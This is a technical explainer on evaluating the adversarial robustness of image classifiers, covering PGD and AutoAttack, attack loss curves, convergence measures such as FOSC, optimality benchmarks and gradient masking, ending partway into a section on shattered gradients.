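# Loss curves and attack convergence as evidence in adversarial robustness evaluation

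## Robust accuracy, attacks and the two kinds of optimisation curve

An adversarial robustness evaluation measures how often a machine-learning model gives the right answer when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Such a network can label more than nine in ten ordinary test pictures correctly but get none of them right after small, well-chosen changes to the pixels.

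Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs adversarial examples. They found them with an optimiser that searched for the change that most increased the network's prediction error. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random testing therefore gives little information about the worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure.

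### Threat model, budget and robust accuracy

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and by how much. It should also state whether the attack is untargeted, so that any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, so that only a label the attacker chose in advance does. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

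The perturbation budget ε is the largest input change the threat model allows, measured in a stated norm. A norm expresses a change to many pixels as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Many evaluations on small colour photographs use ε = 8 in the ℓ∞ norm on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is about 0.031 when pixels run from 0 to 1. Real attackers need not keep within any such bound, and Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly. They defend the practice on the grounds that a model which fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

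Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. It can be interpreted only alongside the attack's budget, which limits how much the attack can change each input. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on pictures of clothing to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The network's robust accuracy was 72.98 per cent at that budget and 8.35 per cent at a budget of 0.2.

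### The attack as an optimisation run

An attack needs a quantity to push up. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label y. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when the model is confident and wrong. For an input x, the attack looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

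The attack loss is the quantity an attack maximises over allowed input changes, so it rises as the attack makes progress. Some papers minimise a quantity instead. For example, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, minimise a margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The negative of this margin is an attack loss.

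For a deep network, nobody can usually solve this problem exactly at an acceptable cost, so attacks search for a good approximate answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and derived a fast attack from that view. This fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied on a multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), which has since become a standard attack. The name refers to descent on the negative loss; in effect the attack climbs. Each step computes

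xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far each pixel moves, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. PGD-10 means ten such steps. Evaluators usually start the run at a random point within the budget, and often repeat it from several starting points.

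An image with two pixels is enough to illustrate one step. The clean input is (0.50, 0.20), with ε = 0.10 in the ℓ∞ norm and α = 0.05, so the first pixel can range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30. The model has two possible labels and assigns the correct one the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 2 − 4a + 2b for pixels a and b. On the clean input this probability is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51.

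Suppose the attack has reached (0.58, 0.17), where the probability of the correct label is 0.505 and the loss is 0.68. The gradient there is (1.98, −0.99), so the loss rises with the first pixel and falls with the second. The sign function turns the gradient into (+1, −1), and the step leads to (0.63, 0.12). The first pixel is now out of bounds, so the projection returns it to 0.60. At (0.60, 0.12), the probability of the correct label is 0.46, the loss is 0.78, and the model gives the wrong answer.

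One more step takes the input to (0.60, 0.10), a corner of the allowed square, and every later step leaves it there. Because z is a linear function of the pixels, that corner is the worst allowed input. A deep network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so an attack that has stopped moving may have reached one of the lower peaks rather than the worst allowed input.

### Why a failed attack proves little

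Any misclassified input that an attack finds within the budget is a real vulnerability, however weak the attack. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because there may be no such input or the attack may have missed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as an asymmetry, since an attacker has to demonstrate only one successful attack while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

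The bias that results has a fixed direction. No attack can reach a loss above the true maximum, so the average loss that an attack reaches is at most the average loss under the worst allowed changes. Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall the model's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity = average worst-case loss − average loss the attack reaches.

Accuracy behaves the same way. If the attack misses an allowed change that would make the model misclassify an image, the evaluator counts that image as a success for the model. The opposite error cannot occur as long as the attack stays within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed change to the same test inputs. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate that becomes more precise with a larger sample. When the attack is weak, a larger sample also makes measured robust accuracy more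 precise, but it does not remove the upward bias.

The overstatement can be very large. Uesato and colleagues re-attacked several published defences with methods that estimate the slope of the loss from small trial changes, without using the model's own gradients. The robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), fell from 75 per cent to under 10 per cent. That of a denoising defence for the larger photographs of ImageNet fell from 75 per cent to zero. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues fell only slightly from 47 per cent. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) later circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the original evaluations had already included attempts to tailor attacks to them.

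Standard tools have reduced the problem but not removed it. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, supplies the scores for RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack does not measure how close it came to the worst case, so a high score may still reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

### Certified bounds

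A verifier replaces the search with a proof. It is a program that tries to show, for one input, that no change within the budget can alter the model's correct answer. One family of methods computes ranges that must contain every output the network could produce on allowed inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeds, and it bounds the true value from below:

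certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst allowed change ≤ measured robust accuracy.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both ends of this interval, using AutoAttack for the upper end. The interval can be wide because a verifier's failure to find a proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative.

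Researchers still rely on attacks partly because proofs work best on networks trained for provability. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that networks trained on attacked inputs are poorly suited to formal guarantees, and that the best certified models still sacrifice more accuracy for robustness than those networks do. A proof also covers only the inputs that the verifier checked. Carlini and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee for new images, which are the ones users care about.

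### Adversarial training and its two trajectories

Adversarial training turns attacks into training material. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem, in which θ stands for the model's weights:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on attacked pictures. A program draws a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each of them with the weights fixed, computes how the loss on the attacked pictures depends on the weights, and changes the weights slightly to lower that loss, then repeats with the next batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this procedure when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the observation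 that the loss goes down in their experiments.

The procedure produces two records, and either may appear in a paper as "the loss curve". The training trajectory is the sequence of weights, losses and accuracies produced during training. Its horizontal axis is the number of weight updates or passes through the data, and the adversarial loss should fall along it. The attack trajectory is the sequence of inputs, losses and gradients produced while one attack runs on one input. Its horizontal axis is the number of attack steps, and the loss should rise along it while the weights stay fixed.

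Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss during both the attack and training. They ran PGD twenty times from random points around the same image, and the loss rose and levelled off within a small number of steps. They then ran the attack from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima with similar loss values, which were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. During training, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 when they reduced the training step size.

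Mądry and colleagues took the falling training curve as a sign that the classifier was becoming more robust. That inference depends on the inner attack. Each point on the curve is the loss that the attack reached, which falls when the model has fewer weaknesses but also when the attack becomes worse at finding them. They observed the second case themselves. At large budgets, networks they trained against FGSM learned to classify the one-step examples correctly but had no robustness to PGD. Catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks vanishes suddenly during one-step training, is a related failure.

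### What the attacker knows, and gradient masking

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and the full details of the defence; Athalye and colleagues withhold only the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw at test time. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, which are sometimes just the label. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

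A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed earlier that an example made for one network often fools another trained on different data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used this to attack a classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service. They queried the classifier, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and built adversarial examples on the substitute. The hosted classifier misclassified 84.24 per cent of these examples.

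An evaluator designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues regard it as the most important part of any evaluation, because the default settings of existing attacks were tuned on existing defences and may well fail on a new one.

How much the choice of attack matters is visible in the results of Mądry and colleagues for a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8 in the ℓ∞ norm:

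| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box, one step (FGSM) | 56.1% |
| White-box, PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| White-box, PGD-20 | 45.8% |
| Transfer, PGD-7 on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| Transfer, PGD-7 on a copy trained on unaltered pictures | 86.0% |

Every row uses the same weights. Each accuracy under attack is a valid upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and an evaluator who had run only the last attack could have reported a robust accuracy of 86.0 per cent without miscalculating anything.

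Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though harmful inputs exist within the budget. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term for models such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no gradient to follow. A gradient may also be too small, be too noisy or point in the wrong direction (*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, 2018). Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, and divide it into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. Masking can also be unintentional. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that networks trained to read ballots looked more robust than they were because some gradients were exactly zero, and traced those zeros to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

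### Two questions for a curve

Someone may look at a loss curve to find out whether the attack worked properly or whether the model is robust.

Whether the attack worked depends on the search, including whether the gradients were useful, the steps were a sensible size and the run was long enough. Uesato and colleagues ask, if the model did admit adversarial inputs, "would the adversarial evaluation detect these inputs?" An attack trajectory is direct evidence on this question because it records the search. For instance, a loss that is still climbing at the last step indicates that the evaluator stopped too early.

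The model's robustness depends on every allowed input, but the attack's trajectory contains only the inputs it visited. Mądry and colleagues found no outliers in 100,000 restarts per image, yet they grant that isolated peaks with a much higher loss may exist. They claim that such peaks are hard for gradient-based attacks to find.

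## Recording an attack run and judging whether it has converged

An attack trajectory can serve as evidence only if the evaluator records it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack software, that many implementations return only the last input they reached, which is not necessarily the best one. Recording the whole trajectory takes little extra compute. Each PGD step already runs a forward pass, which gives the model's scores, and a backward pass, which gives the gradient, and together these supply everything the evaluator needs to log. The only addition is one forward pass at the end, because PGD-10 runs these passes at the starting point and after each of its first nine steps, but not after the tenth.

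### What to log for each input

An evaluator should record the attack loss after every step, along with the best-so-far loss, which is the highest attack loss up to that step. The two curves separate when a step overshoots a peak and lands at a lower loss. If the attack loss swings up and down while the best-so-far loss stays flat, the step size is probably too large. The evaluator should keep both curves for each input, because an average over a thousand inputs can look flat while the loss on fifty of them is still climbing.

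The log should also include the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The margin turns negative when the model gives a wrong answer, whereas cross-entropy has no such threshold when there are more than two labels. For example, at one step the model might assign a probability of 0.40 to the correct label and 0.30 to the next most likely one, which gives a right answer with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. At another step it might assign 0.45 to the correct label and 0.55 to a wrong one, which gives a wrong answer with a lower loss of 0.80. An attack that keeps only the input with the highest loss would discard the second input, even though it fooled the model, so the log should mark every misclassification separately.

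The gradient norm measures the size of the gradient. If it is zero or nearly zero from the first step, the attack has no direction to follow, and the resulting flat loss curve is not evidence of robustness. The share of pixels whose gradient is exactly zero is also worth logging, because an ℓ∞ attack does not change those pixels.

The cosine between successive gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Values near 1 mean the attack is crossing a smooth region. Values near 0 mean the gradient changes direction at almost every step, because the loss surface is rough, the steps are too long or the defence is random. A negative cosine usually means the attack is jumping back and forth across a ridge, and shorter steps may help.

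Failure timing is the attack step at which the model first misclassifies the input. If new failures are still appearing in the last few steps, a longer run would find more of them. Evaluators should state how they number the steps, because conventions differ. Durgule, for instance, records a failure after the first update as step 0.

To measure the last quantity, the evaluator runs the attack on the same input from several random starting points and compares the final losses. A wide spread means that the outcome depends on where the attack began, so further restarts will probably find a worse result for the model. If the spread is narrow, the runs may all have reached the worst case, or the same obstacle may have stopped them all.

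### How the choice of loss changes the curve

The shape of a loss curve depends on which loss the attack maximises. Three are common. They all start from the logits z, the scores that a classifier computes for each label before it converts them to probabilities. With z_y for the logit of the correct label, they are:

cross-entropy = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

margin loss = (largest wrong logit) − z_y

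difference of logits ratio (DLR) = margin loss ÷ (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced the third because the first two depend on the scale of the logits. A network whose logits are all ten times larger makes exactly the same decisions, but its losses differ. In this example the first label is correct:

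| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| (50, 30, 10) | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks along with the loss. It is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, with weight −(1 − p_y) on the correct label y and pᵢ on each wrong label i, where p is the model's probability for a label. As p_y approaches 1, every weight approaches zero, and eventually the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. The sign function then returns zero, so PGD does not move from its starting point.

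Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues that had 81.30 per cent accuracy on clean images. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67 per cent, while the same algorithm with the DLR loss, run from five random starting points, reduced it to 44.50 per cent. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. The cross-entropy attack became far more effective when Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant before running PGD, which does not change the model's predictions.

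Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace such failures to rounding and underflow in floating-point arithmetic, and find that the error depends on the gap between the two largest logits. They object that the margin and DLR losses avoid the problem by ignoring most of the logits. For their own loss, they divide all the logits by that gap, multiply them by a constant, and then compute cross-entropy. They report that this loss produces stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than any of the three losses above.

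The rescaling can hide an attack's progress in the loss curve. With two labels and the constant set to 1, the rescaled gap is 1 at every step, so the loss stays at 0.31 while the model's answer is right and jumps to 1.31 when it becomes wrong. An attack making steady progress would produce a flat line followed by a single jump. The DLR curve is also compressed, since the loss must lie between −1 and 0 while the model is right. It therefore makes sense to log the margin in every run, whichever loss the attack maximises, and to compare attacks on the margin and the number of misclassified inputs.

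### A number for convergence: FOSC

A small gradient is a poor test of whether an attack has converged, although it is the usual sign that an optimiser has reached a peak. The highest allowed loss often lies on the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising and only the budget stops the attack from going further. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure that takes the edge into account, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC).

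Let x be the clean input, δ the change the attack has made so far, and g the gradient of the loss at x + δ. For a small move, the gradient predicts that the loss will change by the inner product of the move and g, which is the sum over pixels of the pixel's move times its gradient. FOSC is the largest gain that this prediction gives for any allowed move:

c = max over ‖δ′‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩.

The inner product splits into ⟨δ′, g⟩ − ⟨δ, g⟩, and only the first part depends on δ′. Under the maximum norm each pixel can be chosen separately. The best choice moves pixel i by ε in the direction of its gradient, which contributes ε|gᵢ|. The sum over all pixels is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute values, so

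c = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩.

Take ε = 0.1 and g = (3, −1), so that ε‖g‖₁ = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If the attack's change is δ = (0.1, 0.05), then ⟨δ, g⟩ = 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 and c = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The first pixel is already at its limit in the useful direction. Moving the second from 0.05 to −0.1 would add 0.15 to ⟨δ, g⟩, which is all of c. If the change is instead δ = (0.1, −0.1), then ⟨δ, g⟩ = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and c = 0.

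A full run on the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, this time starting at the clean input, shows why the gradient norm is misleading:

| Step | Input | Attack loss | Margin | ‖g‖₁ | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.513 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.241 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.15) | 0.644 | 0.10 | 2.85 | 0.143 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.10) | 0.798 | −0.20 | 3.30 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.10) | 0.798 | −0.20 | 3.30 | 0 |

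The gradient grows throughout, even though the attack has reached the worst allowed input by step 2. FOSC falls to zero there.

FOSC is zero either when every pixel with a non-zero gradient sits at its limit in the direction that raises the loss, as in the table, or when the gradient itself is zero. Inside the budget, a zero gradient may mark a peak, a valley or a flat stretch. If g = 0, both terms of the formula vanish and c = 0 for every δ, including δ = 0. An attack on a model with a fully masked gradient therefore has a perfect FOSC of zero before its first step.

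A tiny but nonzero gradient has nearly the same effect, because c scales with g. If the gradient in the worked example were a million times smaller, the unfinished change (0.1, 0.05) would have c = 0.00000015. Dividing c by ε‖g‖₁ removes the scale, so the ratio is 0.375 with either gradient. The ratio is undefined when the gradient is zero, which is itself a useful warning. An evaluator should report FOSC together with the gradient norm or in this divided form.

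The formula also treats ε as the only limit on how far a pixel can move. A fully white pixel cannot become brighter, but the formula still includes the gain from brightening it, so c can stay above zero after the attack has converged. This matters for digit images, which contain many pure black and pure white pixels. Computing c pixel by pixel fixes the problem, with |gᵢ| multiplied by the distance pixel i can still move in the useful direction.

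Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255. They attacked the test images and sorted the results into twenty groups by FOSC between 0 and 0.1. As FOSC decreased across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell, both roughly linearly. In twenty individual attacks, FOSC always fell towards zero, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. A final loss of 2 may be the maximum for one image and well below the maximum for another, so FOSC has the advantage that its target is zero for every image. However, their network had informative gradients, and the correlation may not hold for a model that masks its gradients.

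A positive FOSC can also be evidence that the gradient changed direction during the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) argues in an appendix that, for a single-pixel input, the cosine between successive gradients must be below 1 if FOSC stays above zero after enough steps to reach the edge of the allowed perturbation. If the gradients had all pointed the same way, the attack would have reached the edge and FOSC would be zero.

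### Testing whether a run was long enough

FOSC describes one run at one point. To find out whether a different run would have done better, the evaluator has to make one. Five tests, in rising order of effort, cover the usual faults:

1. Plot the share of misclassified inputs against the number of steps. The curve should flatten well before the last step.
2. Double the number of steps. If robust accuracy falls appreciably, double again. The incomplete-optimisation indicator automates a check for the same fault.
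3. Vary the step size in both directions, by factors of two or more.
4. Add random restarts, and count an input as robust only if it survives all of them.
5. Change the loss, for example from cross-entropy to the margin or DLR loss.

The evaluator should pool the results of all the runs. If the original run succeeds on an image and the doubled run does not, the model has still failed on that image.

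The number of steps an attack needs depends on the step size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a pixel may have to move from one edge of its allowed range to the other, a distance of 2ε, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. Ten steps of ε/8 cover only 1.25ε, so an attack that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. Wang and colleagues note that twelve steps of ε/6 are enough from any starting point. They trained networks with 10 to 40 steps of that size and found that the extra steps improved robustness little or not at all.

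The value of restarts depends on how often a random start succeeds. If a random start leads to a misclassification with probability 0.05 on a given image, ten restarts will all fail 60 per cent of the time and fifty will all fail 8 per cent of the time. If the probability is one in a million, fifty restarts will almost certainly all fail, and their final losses will be similar enough to give false reassurance.

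Doubling the number of steps is the most familiar of these tests, and also the easiest to pass with an attack that has stalled below the maximum loss. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the previous one, for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. With every step size, the loss tended to level off below the best value they could find. Any run that had leveled off by step 500 would have passed a doubling test, even though a better attack reached a higher loss on the same images.

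### APGD and AutoAttack

That better attack was APGD (Auto-PGD), which Croce and Hein designed so that the user sets only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and either halves or keeps the step size at fixed checkpoints. The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. In a 100-step run, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

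At each checkpoint APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best-so-far loss has not risen since then.

In a 100-step run, for example, the first checkpoint comes after 22 steps, and if fewer than 17 of them raised the loss, the attack halves the step size under the first condition. After each halving, the attack continues from the input with the highest loss so far. The search starts wide and gradually becomes local.

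Because of this schedule, APGD explores for longer with more steps, so its loss rises more slowly at first and ends higher. The first 100 steps of a 200-step run differ from a 100-step run, so a doubling test needs two separate runs.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. The average robust accuracies show how much each choice contributed:

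| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the measured accuracy by four to five and a half points, and the automatic step size lowered it by one or two. An evaluator with time for only one extra run should probably change the loss.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The first is APGD with cross-entropy. The second is APGD with a targeted form of DLR, run against each of the nine most likely wrong labels. The third is FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error, again with nine targets. The fourth is Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but not its gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. The three gradient-based attacks take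 100 steps per run.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. In the exception it came within 0.03 points of a result that had needed 180 restarts of 200 steps. Their figures for four CIFAR-10 defences, with ε at or near 8/255, show what the combination adds. The rows give the first author of each defence and the accuracy that remained:

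| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but on the other three networks at least one attack fails almost completely. Agreement between different attacks is therefore better evidence than a long run of any single attack, though all four can miss the same input. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

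### Convergence and optimality

An attack has converged when further steps no longer raise its loss appreciably. It is optimal when no allowed input has a higher loss than the one it found. The tests above give evidence about whether an attack has converged. Measuring how far it is from optimal requires the exact maximum loss over allowed inputs, which is available only for small networks.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made that comparison in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model give a chosen wrong label. Their network had about 20,000 weights and classified MNIST digits with 97 per cent accuracy. For each image they first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong iterative method. They then used Reluplex, a verifier, to check whether any adversarial example lay closer to the image than the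 one the attack had found, and continued by binary search until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

The experiment used ten images with nine wrong labels each, on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained one. In those cases the true minimum was on average about 12 per cent smaller than the distance the attack had found. For the adversarially trained network, the true minimum averaged 0.193 and the attack's distance averaged 0.211. An evaluator who ran the attack on an image with those two values at ε = 0.20 would have recorded it as robust, although an adversarial example existed within the budget.

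Some errors were larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the one the attack found, and for one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network the gap ranged from 21 to 47 per cent across the target labels. Gradient descent had moved away from the nearest adversarial example at the start and settled in a worse local minimum. Random steps before the descent did not help much, but a small step in the right direction was enough for the attack to find the true minimum. When the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for others. Restarts and extra targets are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests.

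Carlini, Katz and their colleagues nevertheless took the results to support gradient-based attacks, since a typical error of 12 per cent is small compared with that of one-step methods. Both conclusions apply only to networks with fewer than a hundred hidden units and to searches that the verifier could finish. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), later work, including *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), made exact searches more efficient.

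### Comparing attacks when the exact answer is unknown

For larger networks, Cinà and colleagues replace the unknown minimum with the best result that any attack has found. They run every attack in a large pool on the same images and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They then plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, once for the attack they want to score and once for these best results, and compare the areas under the two curves:

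optimality = (A₀ − area for the attack) ÷ (A₀ − area for the best results).

Here A₀ is the area if no attack worked. It equals the clean accuracy times the budget at which the best results bring robust accuracy to zero. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within that budget scores 0.

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known adversarial perturbations for them are 0.02 and 0.04. The best curve reaches zero at a budget of 0.04, so A₀ is 0.04, and the area under the curve is the average perturbation size, 0.03. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.03 and 0.04 has an area of 0.035. Its optimality is (0.04 − 0.035) ÷ (0.04 − 0.03), or 50 per cent, even though it finds an adversarial example for both images.

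Cinà and colleagues scored 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. They allowed each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored 97.6 per cent, ordinary APGD 97.5 per cent and one-step FGSM 62.9 per cent. No attack reached 100 per cent, and none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

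Differences between implementations of the same attack were sometimes larger than differences between attacks. For ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 per cent in its original code and about 26 per cent in another library. That library made five random starts by default, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could look for smaller perturbations. For ℓ∞ perturbations on ImageNet, APGD scored 97 per cent in one library and 39.1 per cent in the original code. The library used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. An evaluation that reports only "APGD" leaves out the implementation and its settings, which can affect the result more than the choice of attack.

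Scionis and colleagues extended the idea in July 2026 by building ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful perturbation. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives queries (forward or backward passes) to the attack that raises the optimality score most per query. They built the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 models for ℓ1 perturbations, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞.

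At AutoAttack's standard reference budgets, one for each norm and dataset, the advantage was smaller and depended on the norm:

| Norm | Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower with the ensemble |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower with the ensemble |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points lower with AutoAttack |

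For one ImageNet model under ℓ2 perturbations, robust accuracy was 20.3 per cent against AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent against the ensemble, so the standard AutoAttack score was at least 4.8 points too high. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most published evaluations use, AutoAttack is slightly stronger than the ensemble at the usual budget.

The procedure's use of queries can help in planning a single evaluation, because starting a new run was usually more effective than continuing one that had settled. In the 12,000-query ensemble for ℓ∞, 8,700 queries went to random restarts. The first runs of both APGD variants stopped at 700 queries, although the limit was 1,000.

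These scores share a weakness with the restart test. An optimality of 99 per cent means an attack came close to the best result in its pool, and Scionis and colleagues included only gradient-based attacks in theirs. They acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. On such a model, all the attacks could stop at the same poor result and all receive high scores.

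## Checking for masked gradients

Gradient-based attacks may give similar results only because the same masked gradients stopped them all, so an evaluator also needs to check the gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed much of the method for doing this. They identified three kinds of obfuscated gradients, found a way to overcome each, and listed five warning signs that obfuscated gradients have caused an attack to fail.

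### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the loss. The gradient is exactly zero, and the attack's loss curve is flat from the first step. Other operations produce a gradient that is wrong but not zero. The attack then changes the image, but its loss wanders or settles at a low value, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

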